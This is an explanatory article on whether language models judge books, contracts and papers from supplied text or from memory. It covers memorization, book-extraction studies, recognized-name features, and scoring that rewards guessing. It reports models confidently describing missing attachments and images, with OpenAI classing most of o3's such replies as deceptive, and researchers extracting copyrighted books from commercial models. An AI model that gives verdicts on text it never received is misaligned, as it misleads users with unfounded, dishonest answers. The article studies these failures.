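# Judging a document from its text and judging it from memory: how language models assess books, contracts and papers

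## What is the difference between judging a text and recalling what was said about it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People ask these programs to assess documents, such as whether a novel suits a school library, whether a contract contains an unfair clause, or whether a scientific paper deserves publication. They can paste in the whole document or give only its title. The model will usually reply in either case, and the two replies can look much the same. A reply to the whole document is based on its text, while a reply to the title alone is based on whatever the model retained from training, which may include the document itself, reviews of it, or nothing about it at all.

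### Where an answer comes from

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters, often many billions of them. During training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The weights come to hold tendencies about which words follow which, and many facts, rather than a filed copy of each document. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's model Claude, describes these facts as a side effect of learning to predict text. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Answering from the weights, with no document supplied, is called *parametric recall*.

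The other source is the input the model receives when it is asked. The question, any instructions, any attached file and the conversation so far all go into the *context window*, the limited amount of input a model can take into account at once. A document placed there for the current task is *supplied text*. Anthropic puts the limit for its flagship models at a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so most books now fit. But in its technical documentation, Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy falls as it fills up.

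Many products also let the model search the web and add what it finds to the window. The search may return the document itself or only a *secondary description*, meaning anything others have written about it, such as a review, a summary, a news report or a list of banned titles. The American Library Association's *The Book Report* (2026) mentions a website, the National Book Rating Index, whose prompt directs ChatGPT to book-rating sites to generate summaries. A model that follows the prompt may have plenty of text in its window but none of it from the book. Research can also use descriptions in place of the books, as Thelwall and Cox (2025) did in *Estimating the quality of academic books from their descriptions with ChatGPT*. Neither case counts as supplied text in the sense used here.

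Even specialists find it hard to trace a model's answer to its source, because training does not record which page a statement came from. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews methods intended to trace a prediction to particular training examples or parts of the network. These methods require a lot of computation and full access to the weights, and the two families of methods that Augenstein's group compared produced different explanations.

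### Four states, one invented novel

Suppose a parent asks whether an invented novel, *The Ferry at Low Water*, is suitable for twelve-year-olds. Thirteen-year-old Tess works a river ferry with her grandfather. In chapter 31 of 40, he tries to drown himself and Tess pulls him out, a scene described frankly over four pages. The book has no sexual content. Reviewers praised its tenderness but did not mention the last quarter, to avoid spoilers. A parents' group confused the book with another title and put it on a list of novels with "sexual content", which two newspapers printed.

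If the model has the text in its input, it can answer from chapter 31. A good reply identifies the scene and its location, notes that there is nothing sexual, and perhaps suggests that an adult read along. The parent can turn to the page and check.

In another case, the parent gives only the title, but the model has memorized much of the novel's wording. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that the amount of wording a model retains differs greatly between books. The reply may get Tess and the ferry right, and even reproduce the opening lines, yet describe the grandfather's attempt as an accident, because websites quote openings far more often than chapter 31.

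A model whose weights hold only other people's descriptions of the book will probably call it a tender coming-of-age story and add that some parents have objected to its sexual content. The description comes from the reviews and leaves out the one scene the parent needed to hear about. The added claim comes from the list and is false.

A model that has only the title can still guess what the book is like. Ferries and low water suggest a quiet adventure with mild peril, fine from age ten, but this guess is not based on the book itself. The model should respond with *abstention*, which means declining to give a verdict because the available information does not support one. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the word more broadly, to include refusals on grounds of harm. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when they should, and under its marking instructions a direct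 answer without sufficient caveats or expressed uncertainty does not count as abstention. Asking for the text would count. "Probably fine for most twelve-year-olds" would be harder to classify, and a hurried parent is likely to take it as a yes.

All four replies could be the same length, with a few lines of plot, a remark on themes and a recommended age. A model learns this form from thousands of reading guides in its training data and can reproduce it without having the particular book. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books, giving title and author but no text. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies were refusals, and average reply length was between 2,500 and 5,000 characters. A long, orderly answer is therefore no sign that the model was given the book's text. The books were mostly well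 known, and the models had presumably learned a good deal about them, so the figures do not show what happens with obscure books.

Human readers are in a similar position more often than they admit. Comment's *How to Talk About Books You Haven't Read*, a review of Pierre Bayard's book of the same name, lists the marks Bayard gives every title he mentions: unknown to him, skimmed, heard about, or forgotten. A model's reply normally doesn't include such a mark.

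The states also overlap, since a model that has the text in its window still has its weights. In a test described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers gave a model a version of Harry Potter with many of the characters renamed, and its summary still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. A *context-memory conflict* occurs when the supplied text contradicts what the model recalls. *Faithfulness to the text* is the degree to which the supplied text supports an answer, whether or not the text is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article which states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that reports a rejection would be unfaithful even if the article were mistaken. Likewise, if a novel puts Tower Bridge in the London of 1850, decades before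 it was built, a faithful account of the novel doesn't correct the error.

### What recall can and cannot answer

How much a missing text matters depends on the question. "How old is Tess?" asks for a fact that one sentence in the novel or in a review can supply. A model can answer such a question well from memory if enough people wrote the fact down. Researchers measure this kind of recall with *closed-book* tests, in which the model answers without the text; in an *open-book* test it has the text. For instance, the parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests models without any tools on 2,104 factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) likewise separates recall from tests of how well a model uses text or search results.

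Open-book tests have a weakness of their own, called *contamination*. A test is contaminated when its documents, questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, define contamination as unintended overlap between training and test data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and later discussions of the test items as well as exact copies. A model could therefore score well on an open-book exam about *Jane Eyre* while making little use of the text it was given.

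A model can answer yes to "Is there a suicide attempt anywhere in the book?" from a single passage, but it needs the whole text to answer no. Reviews seldom list what a book lacks, so a review that doesn't mention a suicide attempt is weak evidence that there isn't one. Partial memory of the wording is not much better. If a model remembers thirty of a book's forty scenes well enough to use them, and the only relevant scene is equally likely to be any of the forty, recall will miss it one time in four, and the reply won't indicate that the model's memory was incomplete.

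Recall can also err in the other direction. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, half of the books had drawn formal challenges in American schools or libraries. Replies mentioned sexual content for 87.5% of the challenged books, on average, while the researchers estimate that 60–70% of those books contain any. They conclude that the models exaggerate a real association. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the excess was larger for books with no record of a challenge. Replies about those books mentioned sexual content 44.5% of the time, against an estimated true share of about 5%. Part of the inflation probably comes from the method, since the researchers counted mentions by matching keywords, which may also register a reply that a book has *no* sex scenes, and some of the prompts asked directly about explicit or controversial material. Still, a librarian could not have used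 those replies as a record of what is in the books.

The parent's question, whether the book is suitable, calls for a judgment of the whole book. The answer depends on facts, on what is present or absent, and on how the parts weigh against each other. Four frank pages near the end of a hopeful book, for example, affect the judgment differently from four left unresolved. Tests of whole-book summaries give some idea of what recall loses. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, both with the full text and from title and author alone, and then matched each sentence of the summaries to chapters. When the models had only the title and author, 23% of sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5% when they had the text. Smaller models account for much of this gap, and an unmatched sentence need not be false. In summaries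 written by people, 9% of sentences matched no chapter, often because they gave background such as the year of the setting. Even with the text, the models' summaries emphasised the novels' endings more than human summaries did.

For very famous books, the advantage of working from the text shrinks and sometimes reverses. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, compared summaries written from the text with summaries written from memory for 25 classics, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as both writers and judges. Summaries from the text won on average under every combination of writer and judge, but summaries from memory won many of the comparisons for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The judging model had to pick the more complete summary without seeing the book, so an invented episode could have earned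 credit. However, the researchers checked samples for those four books by hand and broadly agreed with the scores. The finding may not extend to contracts or new novels, since few of them have been written about as much as these classics.

Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can take an evaluation second-hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) sets out Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, on which judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". The principle remains contested, as Tooming (2026) notes, and opponents hold that a competent critic's word can be enough. Even on their view, a judgement recalled from a model's weights is hard to justify. Someone who relies on a critic can look into that critic's record and sincerity, whereas training blends the opinions of many critics, and of many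 people who never opened the book, into one unattributed opinion.

A model can't judge a text without drawing on its training. It can take the standard for judging a book from memory, but its evidence about the book has to come from the text. To assess *The Ferry at Low Water*, for example, it needs some idea of what twelve-year-olds can handle, which has to come from training or from the person asking.

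### Why contested documents are a hard case

Recall can be unreliable for a contested book even though the training data contains a lot about it, because much of that writing comes from people who want to remove or defend the book. Yu and colleagues point out that training data will include press releases from the American Library Association, news reports of challenges and advocacy from both sides, all of which link a title to a few categories such as sex or race. A model can learn that link without ever having processed a chapter.

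Many of the people who produce this material have not read the book either. The American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) reports that 94% of the titles challenged in 2025 were on lists of several books, often ones the challengers had not read. The association campaigns against removals, so its account of its opponents calls for some caution. But a school superintendent in Walton County who had just banned several books said himself that he had not read "one paragraph" of them, in a statement quoted by PEN America.

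Lists are also compiled from other lists. WVTF's *The plot twist behind the strategy of some book ban advocates* (2023) reports that parents who challenge books often work from lists compiled by opponents of book bans. One Virginia group assembled more than 1,000 titles from a "list of lists" that included a bookshop's promotional list. Repetition in training data tends to strengthen a model's associations, even though fifty copies of a list carry no more information than one. Each reprint would therefore strengthen the model's association between *The Ferry at Low Water* and its mistaken entry.

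When sources disagree about a book, a model's weights can hold incompatible claims about it. Augenstein calls this intra-memory conflict and links it to uncertain, unstable answers, so rewording a question may change which claim the model repeats. Supplying the book's text would settle part of the disagreement. A reader can check whether a novel contains a sex scene, but people who have read the scene will still dispute whether it makes the novel unfit for a school. The partisan material mixes these two questions, and a parent learns rather little about a book's contents from either side's descriptions. The American Library Association says that campaigners pull excerpts out of context and that rating sites attach labels such as "gender ideology", while its own entry for the young adult novel *Damsel* opens with "acclaimed and award-winning".

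## How much of a text does a model remember from training?

A language model retains little of the exact wording of most documents, but nearly all the wording of a handful of famous books. Much of the difference comes from how often each text appeared in the training data.

### How repetition fixes wording in the weights

Each time a sentence appears in training, the model's weights are adjusted to make each token in it slightly more likely to follow the tokens before it. One appearance has a small effect, which adjustments for millions of other sentences can wear away, but hundreds of appearances reinforce it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so each tenfold increase in repetitions adds about the same amount. The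 amount grows in the same way with model size and prompt length.

Small differences for single tokens become very large over a passage. The probability that a model produces a particular passage of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 50%, its chance of producing the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token the chance is about 0.5%, and at 99% it is about 60%. This helps explain why a model can recite one book from its training data and not another.

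Two experiments controlled the number of exposures. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted texts into training a set number of times, then gave the models pairs of paraphrases, only one of which had been in the data. The models began to favour the inserted wording after as few as four repetitions, which does not mean they could recite it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested a single exposure. They re-ran one stage of training for a small model, OLMo 2 1B, using 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly including one document from each pair. One exposure made a document more predictable to the model on average, but rarely by enough to show that the model had trained on it.

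A famous novel appears in training data many times, in full copies, different editions and quotations, so a model may retain long stretches of it. A model probably retains a standard software licence at least as well, since many projects copy it word for word. The closest measurement is in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, where Meta's Llama models could complete the copyright notice in a novel published after their training, but nothing else in it apart from popular quotations.

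An obscure paper may appear in full only once or twice in the training data, while several indexes reprint its abstract, so a model is more likely to know the abstract than the methods section. A private contract normally doesn't appear at all, unless someone leaked it or filed it publicly. A model could still recite a governing-law clause that thousands of other contracts share, but it would have no source for the price or notice period the parties agreed on.

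Models remember little of the exact wording of ordinary web pages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese pages, tested each model on 1,000 prompts from such documents. In over 99% of cases, the output matched the real continuation for six words or fewer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports similarly low overlap even when the model was given the first half of a document. One of the exceptions was a long Estonian medical text that had appeared in the training data at least five times, as well as in translation.

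### How much of a book comes back

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates two terms that people often use interchangeably. *Memorization* means that the weights hold a text in some form, and *extraction* means that the model reproduces it. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, to count as extraction, because shorter matches can come from ordinary predictability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), for example, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia text from outside its training data about 24% as often as those of text from inside it.

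*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could fill in missing names in passages from 571 works of fiction. It used 100 short passages from each book and hid the character's name, which was the only personal name in the passage. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and scored zero, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 49% on *Jane Eyre*. Its averages for groups of books were much lower: 24% for novels published before 1923, 3% for bestsellers, and about 2% both for English-language fiction from outside Britain and America and for a group of novels by Black authors.

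These models are now old, and a correct name shows only that a model connects a passage with a book. Later studies tested whether models can reproduce the exact wording. *Extracting memorized pieces* covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, and measured how much of the book such passages covered.

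| Book | Model | Share of the book covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | about 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | about 49% |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | about 6% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | about 4% |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | every model tested | under 0.4% |

The 96% figure for Harry Potter depends on the low threshold, and it falls to 43% if the model has to reproduce a passage at least half the time. Llama 3.1 70B remembered more than any other model in the study, yet its share was still below 2% for most of the 200 books. Differences between models matter as much as differences between books, since the three models in the *Alchemist* rows differ despite being similar in size.

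Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts yielded 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a romance, with any of the four models.

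These figures are not a ranking of the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal is weak evidence of how much a model has memorized. The researchers also chose most of the books because an earlier Llama model had memorized them, so well-remembered books are overrepresented in the sample. All four models are more than a year old.

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, makes a much larger, disputed claim that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper, who worked on both book-extraction studies above, argues that the measure behind this figure is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words and pools the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. Those attempts produce about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. The prompt also includes a detailed summary of the excerpt, which can reveal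 the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper does contain some genuine recitations hundreds of words long. The objection to the 85–90% figure seems sound, given how often a model can guess even ten tokens correctly.

### Why reciting passages doesn't give a verdict

The standard test of memorization gives a model the lines before a passage and checks what it writes next. If a model had memorized every line of *The Ferry at Low Water*, the invented novel in which Tess's grandfather tries to drown himself in chapter 31, this test would show it. But a parent who asks whether the book contains a suicide attempt doesn't have the lines that lead into the scene. *Extracting memorized pieces* points out that someone would need about half of a book already to recover the whole book this way.

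How much of a text a model seems to remember depends on how much of it the user supplies. With the same weights, Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of *Beloved* from 50-token openings and nearly 80% from 800-token openings. A request that gives only a title includes none of the book's wording, so it may retrieve little of what the weights store.

To answer the parent's question properly, the model would also have to search everything it retains of the book and pick out the relevant scenes. Ordinary text generation doesn't guarantee such a search. If the words "grandfather", "river" and "Tess" are associated most strongly with a gentle coming-of-age story, the model can answer from that association even though it would complete chapter 31 correctly if given that chapter's first page.

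Some evidence suggests that models can search their memory in simple cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers trained models on invented diary entries and then asked for every entry by a particular diarist and no others. Every kind of model they tested could do this once it was large enough, regardless of the number or length of the entries. But the diarist's name linked the entries. To answer a question about suicide or an unfair contract term, a model has to find passages by their content, and the relevant passage may never use the obvious word.

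A model could in principle avoid the problem by first reciting the book into its context window, then working from the recitation much as it would from supplied text. This might work for a few books, but extracting the near-complete Harry Potter from Claude took 480 successive requests and cost about $120. People asking whether a book suits a twelve-year-old don't do this, and for most books the model would soon start making up the text.

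### Knowing a book through what others wrote about it

Popularity affects how well a model knows a work's contents, as well as its wording. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found a correlational and causal link between a model's accuracy on factual questions and the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. By this measure, a review that names Tess and her ferry counts as much as a page of the novel that names both. Models have improved a great deal since, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still treats the loss and distortion of rare knowledge as an open problem.

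Chang and colleagues compared GPT-4's score on the name test for each book with the number of web pages containing exact phrases from it. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the search engine or dataset (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). For later books it was only 0.21 to 0.41. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 between the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads and how closely a Llama model could continue its text. They tested only 32 books, and a correlation of that size leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Five books added to Project Gutenberg, a free online library, after the model's training scored low regardless of their popularity. *OWL* (2025) also found high scores for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and scores near zero for less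 prominent works.

The evidence that models know plots better than details is more indirect. Ahmed and colleagues recovered no qualifying passage of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, yet the model wrote scenes with the right characters in roughly the right situation. They saw this with every book and model they tested, but looked only at informal samples and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

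Among the novel summaries that Hicke and colleagues collected, those written from title and author alone had no sentence about 42% of the chapters, compared with 27% when the models had the text. They also contained fewer names and followed the order of events less closely. One would expect such summaries from a model that knows the outline of a story and is less sure of the middle, but a model that had learned the novel itself and forgotten parts of it could also produce them.

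*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that knowing a book in outline can mislead a model. Models summarized well-known books without the text, then scored their own and each other's summaries. When asked to justify their scores, most models made mistakes about characters, events or the timeline, and some of these mistakes were significant.

Recent models can summarize popular research papers very well from memory. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the titles, without subtitles, of 849 papers that had topped a daily list on the AI site Hugging Face, and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 against a reference summary. The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December, presumably because the training data thinned out around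 then.

The lower figure is as informative as the higher one. If the model had little or no training data on the December papers, it could get about half the marks by guessing from a title. The higher figure is for some of the most discussed papers in the field, and it measures the kind of information an abstract usually gives. The test did not examine whether the controls were adequate or the tables support the claims, which a reviewer also needs to know.

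None of these results distinguishes what a model learned from a work itself from what it learned from descriptions of it. When Chang and colleagues searched the web for random phrases from copyrighted novels, the pages they found included Goodreads reviews, Amazon listings and study guides on LitCharts and CourseHero. Study guides often combine chapter-by-chapter summaries with quotations, so a model can learn both the plot and some of the wording from one page. Popular books have more full copies and more guides, so a correlation with popularity doesn't show which of these the model learned from. The memory-based summaries of *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* that did so well in the comparison by Fu and colleagues may also draw on published summaries, since both books have plenty of them.

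A long passage reproduced word for word is better evidence than a plot fact that a model trained on the book itself. If a model reproduces thousands of consecutive words of a novel, copies of the novel must have been in its training data. Short passages are weaker evidence. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could still complete famous quotations that appear in one. Seven larger models in the same study all retained the same two stretches of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model retrained without exact copies of certain passages could still complete some of them, probably from near-copies and fragments. A plot fact, such as the grandfather's attempt to drown himself, has no exact wording to compare, so we cannot tell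 from an answer alone whether the model got it from chapter 31 or from a reader's blog.

### Whether a model can report what it was trained on

Asking a model whether a book was in its training data gives only weak evidence, because training normally keeps no record of sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know. They showed that developers could change this by giving every training document an identifier and then teaching the model to cite it. Their experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show that an ordinary chatbot can cite its training sources.

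Without such training, a model asked about its data tends to give a general account of how developers build language models. *Self-Cognition in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, quotes a model that said it had learned from research papers, technical documentation and code repositories, that the details were proprietary, and that training data typically includes web pages, books and articles. The model could have learned all of this from articles about other models. Similarly, a model could reply "Yes, I'm familiar with that novel" when its training data included only a few reviews of the book.

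Even outside investigators who can measure a model's probabilities have trouble telling whether a particular document was in its training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which most tests for this barely did better than chance. Some tests that appeared to work had picked up differences in date or style between the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't. The 2026 paper instead treats exposure as a dose, measured by how many times a sentence appeared in training.

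Training on a collection is easier to detect than training on a single document. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs of documents give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection, provided the investigator has similar documents from outside the training data and a closely related model for comparison. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its catalogue, but not whether the data included a particular novel. Banaei and colleagues also found that 89% of the average effect survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training can hide what a model remembers without removing it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama 3.1 reproduced almost nothing of nine books, but later tests showed that it still held much of the text of five.

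Models have some knowledge of themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that a model could learn to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the same information could. With similar training, a model might learn to predict whether it could continue a given page of *Beloved*. That prediction would be useful, but it would not show whether the model had learned the page from the novel or from a website of quotations.

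## Why do models give verdicts on documents they have not been shown?

A model may judge a document it doesn't have because the title is familiar, because its training rewarded answering over admitting ignorance, or because a file or web page failed to load and the model answered as if it had loaded. These causes often act together, and the reply seldom shows which ones were involved.

### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

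After its first stage of training, a model continues whatever text it is given. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this when run without the usual chat formatting. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball, although it had no information about anyone of that name, because such a sentence normally ends with a sport. After that first stage, developers train the model to act as an assistant. When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name.

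Researchers can partly trace this change inside the network. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and some patterns in them respond to a recognizable thing, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Researchers call these patterns *features*. In Haiku, the process seems to run as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model leans towards declining by default.
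2. An unfamiliar name activates other features that strengthen this tendency.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known name" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
4. Features linked to the name and the question then supply the answer, in this case basketball.

A model can recognize a name without having the fact the user wants. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Its known-name features were weakly active. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features, and the model eventually declined. When asked about a less prominent researcher, it declined without any intervention.

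Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, cities, films and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the smallest Gemma model, one feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and another to the altered title *20 Angry Men*. The same two features distinguished known names from unknown ones in all four categories.

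The researchers then altered these activations while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the small Gemma model decline almost every time, and removing its influence made refusals much less frequent. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer to a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, that the unaltered model had declined to answer. The unfamiliar-name feature also weakened the parts of the network that normally bring facts about a name into the answer.

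The interventions were strong (in Gemma, about twice the size of the activations they altered), and their effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. In Haiku, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Familiarity therefore affects whether a model answers, but it can't be the whole explanation. All these models date from 2024, and a model from late 2026 may work differently.

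The experiments also used short factual questions, and none of the names belonged to a book or a contract. If the mechanism carries over to titles, a model is most likely to give an unfounded verdict on a document whose title it recognizes but whose contents it barely knows. An obscure title should leave the "can't answer" features active, while a model may know a very famous book well enough to describe it fairly. The invented novel *The Ferry at Low Water* would fall in between, because a model might recognize its title from the parents' group's mistaken list alone.

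By Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a model knows a film if it can correctly give just two facts of the kind found in a catalogue, such as the director and year of release, neither of which reveals what happens in the film.

### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

Some false answers come from the first stage of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Many details of an obscure novel are similarly arbitrary and rare in the data.

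Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about novels, such as how old Tess is in *The Ferry at Low Water*, but doesn't include the novels. Two models answer the same 60 correctly from memory. For each of the other 40, a guess based on the title and the type of book has a one in four chance of being right. One model abstains on all 40. The other guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

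| Scoring of a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Minus 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Minus 4 points | 60 | −50 |

If false answers carry no penalty, the guessing model scores ten points higher. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will therefore keep the one that gave 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

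*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being correct, is greater than the confidence threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 4 points at 80%, so a model with a one-in-four chance of being correct should abstain under both.

Real models show the same trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, includes results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which the models took without web access. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left about half unanswered. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

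Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification, which is what a model should do when a document is missing. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade open-ended replies, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower on its scale than a fair reply that contains invented details.

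Unlike most of these tests, the question of whether a novel suits a twelve-year-old has no answer key, so developers have to rely on people or other models to rate the replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. A rater who hasn't read the book can't spot an invented scene, and may well prefer a tidy page on themes and reading age to a request for the text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to a related bias toward replies that agree with the rater. This could matter when authors ask about their own work, since many hope to hear that it is good.

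Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy earns the most points, but they do not measure how many unsupported verdicts result from it. Developers also train for things other than benchmark scores. The fall in wrong answers from 75% to 26% suggests that a company can greatly reduce guessing before the benchmarks change.

*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a mathematical argument that every language model must give false answers to some possible inputs. This does little to excuse a verdict on a missing file. A model can be wrong about what it knows, but it can detect that a file is missing without knowing what the file contains.

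### When the attachment never arrives

Someone who attaches a file usually sees its name on the screen, but the model receives only what the software puts in its context window. If the upload fails, or the file is a scan from which the software extracts no text, the model may receive a request to assess "the attached chapter" without the chapter. The request still implies that the text is there.

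Researchers have studied how models answer questions about missing material mainly by removing pictures and leaving the questions unchanged. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from research papers, and classed 87% of its o3 model's replies as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, which came out in August 2025.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The test closely resembles that training, so the 9% figure may be too optimistic for other kinds of missing material. Progress was smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. The model abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

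In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found much higher failure rates in models from the same period. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to number plates, and sent them without the images. On average, every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, while Gemini 3 Pro gave an exact count of 98 people in a crowd when asked about a different image.

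It is unclear why this rate is so far above OpenAI's 9%. OpenAI's figure is for a reasoning model answering questions about charts, whereas Asadi and colleagues covered many subjects and ran some models with little or no reasoning. Their method may also exaggerate how often models describe an imaginary picture. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted a reply against the model unless it mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. A vague answer that described nothing would therefore count too, although it would still leave the user unaware that the upload had failed.

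When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, the failure rate for most of them rose to between 90% and 100%. Models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the interface for software developers, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed that difference. A user who writes "read the attached contract closely and rely only on its wording" might therefore make the model less likely to detect that no contract is attached.

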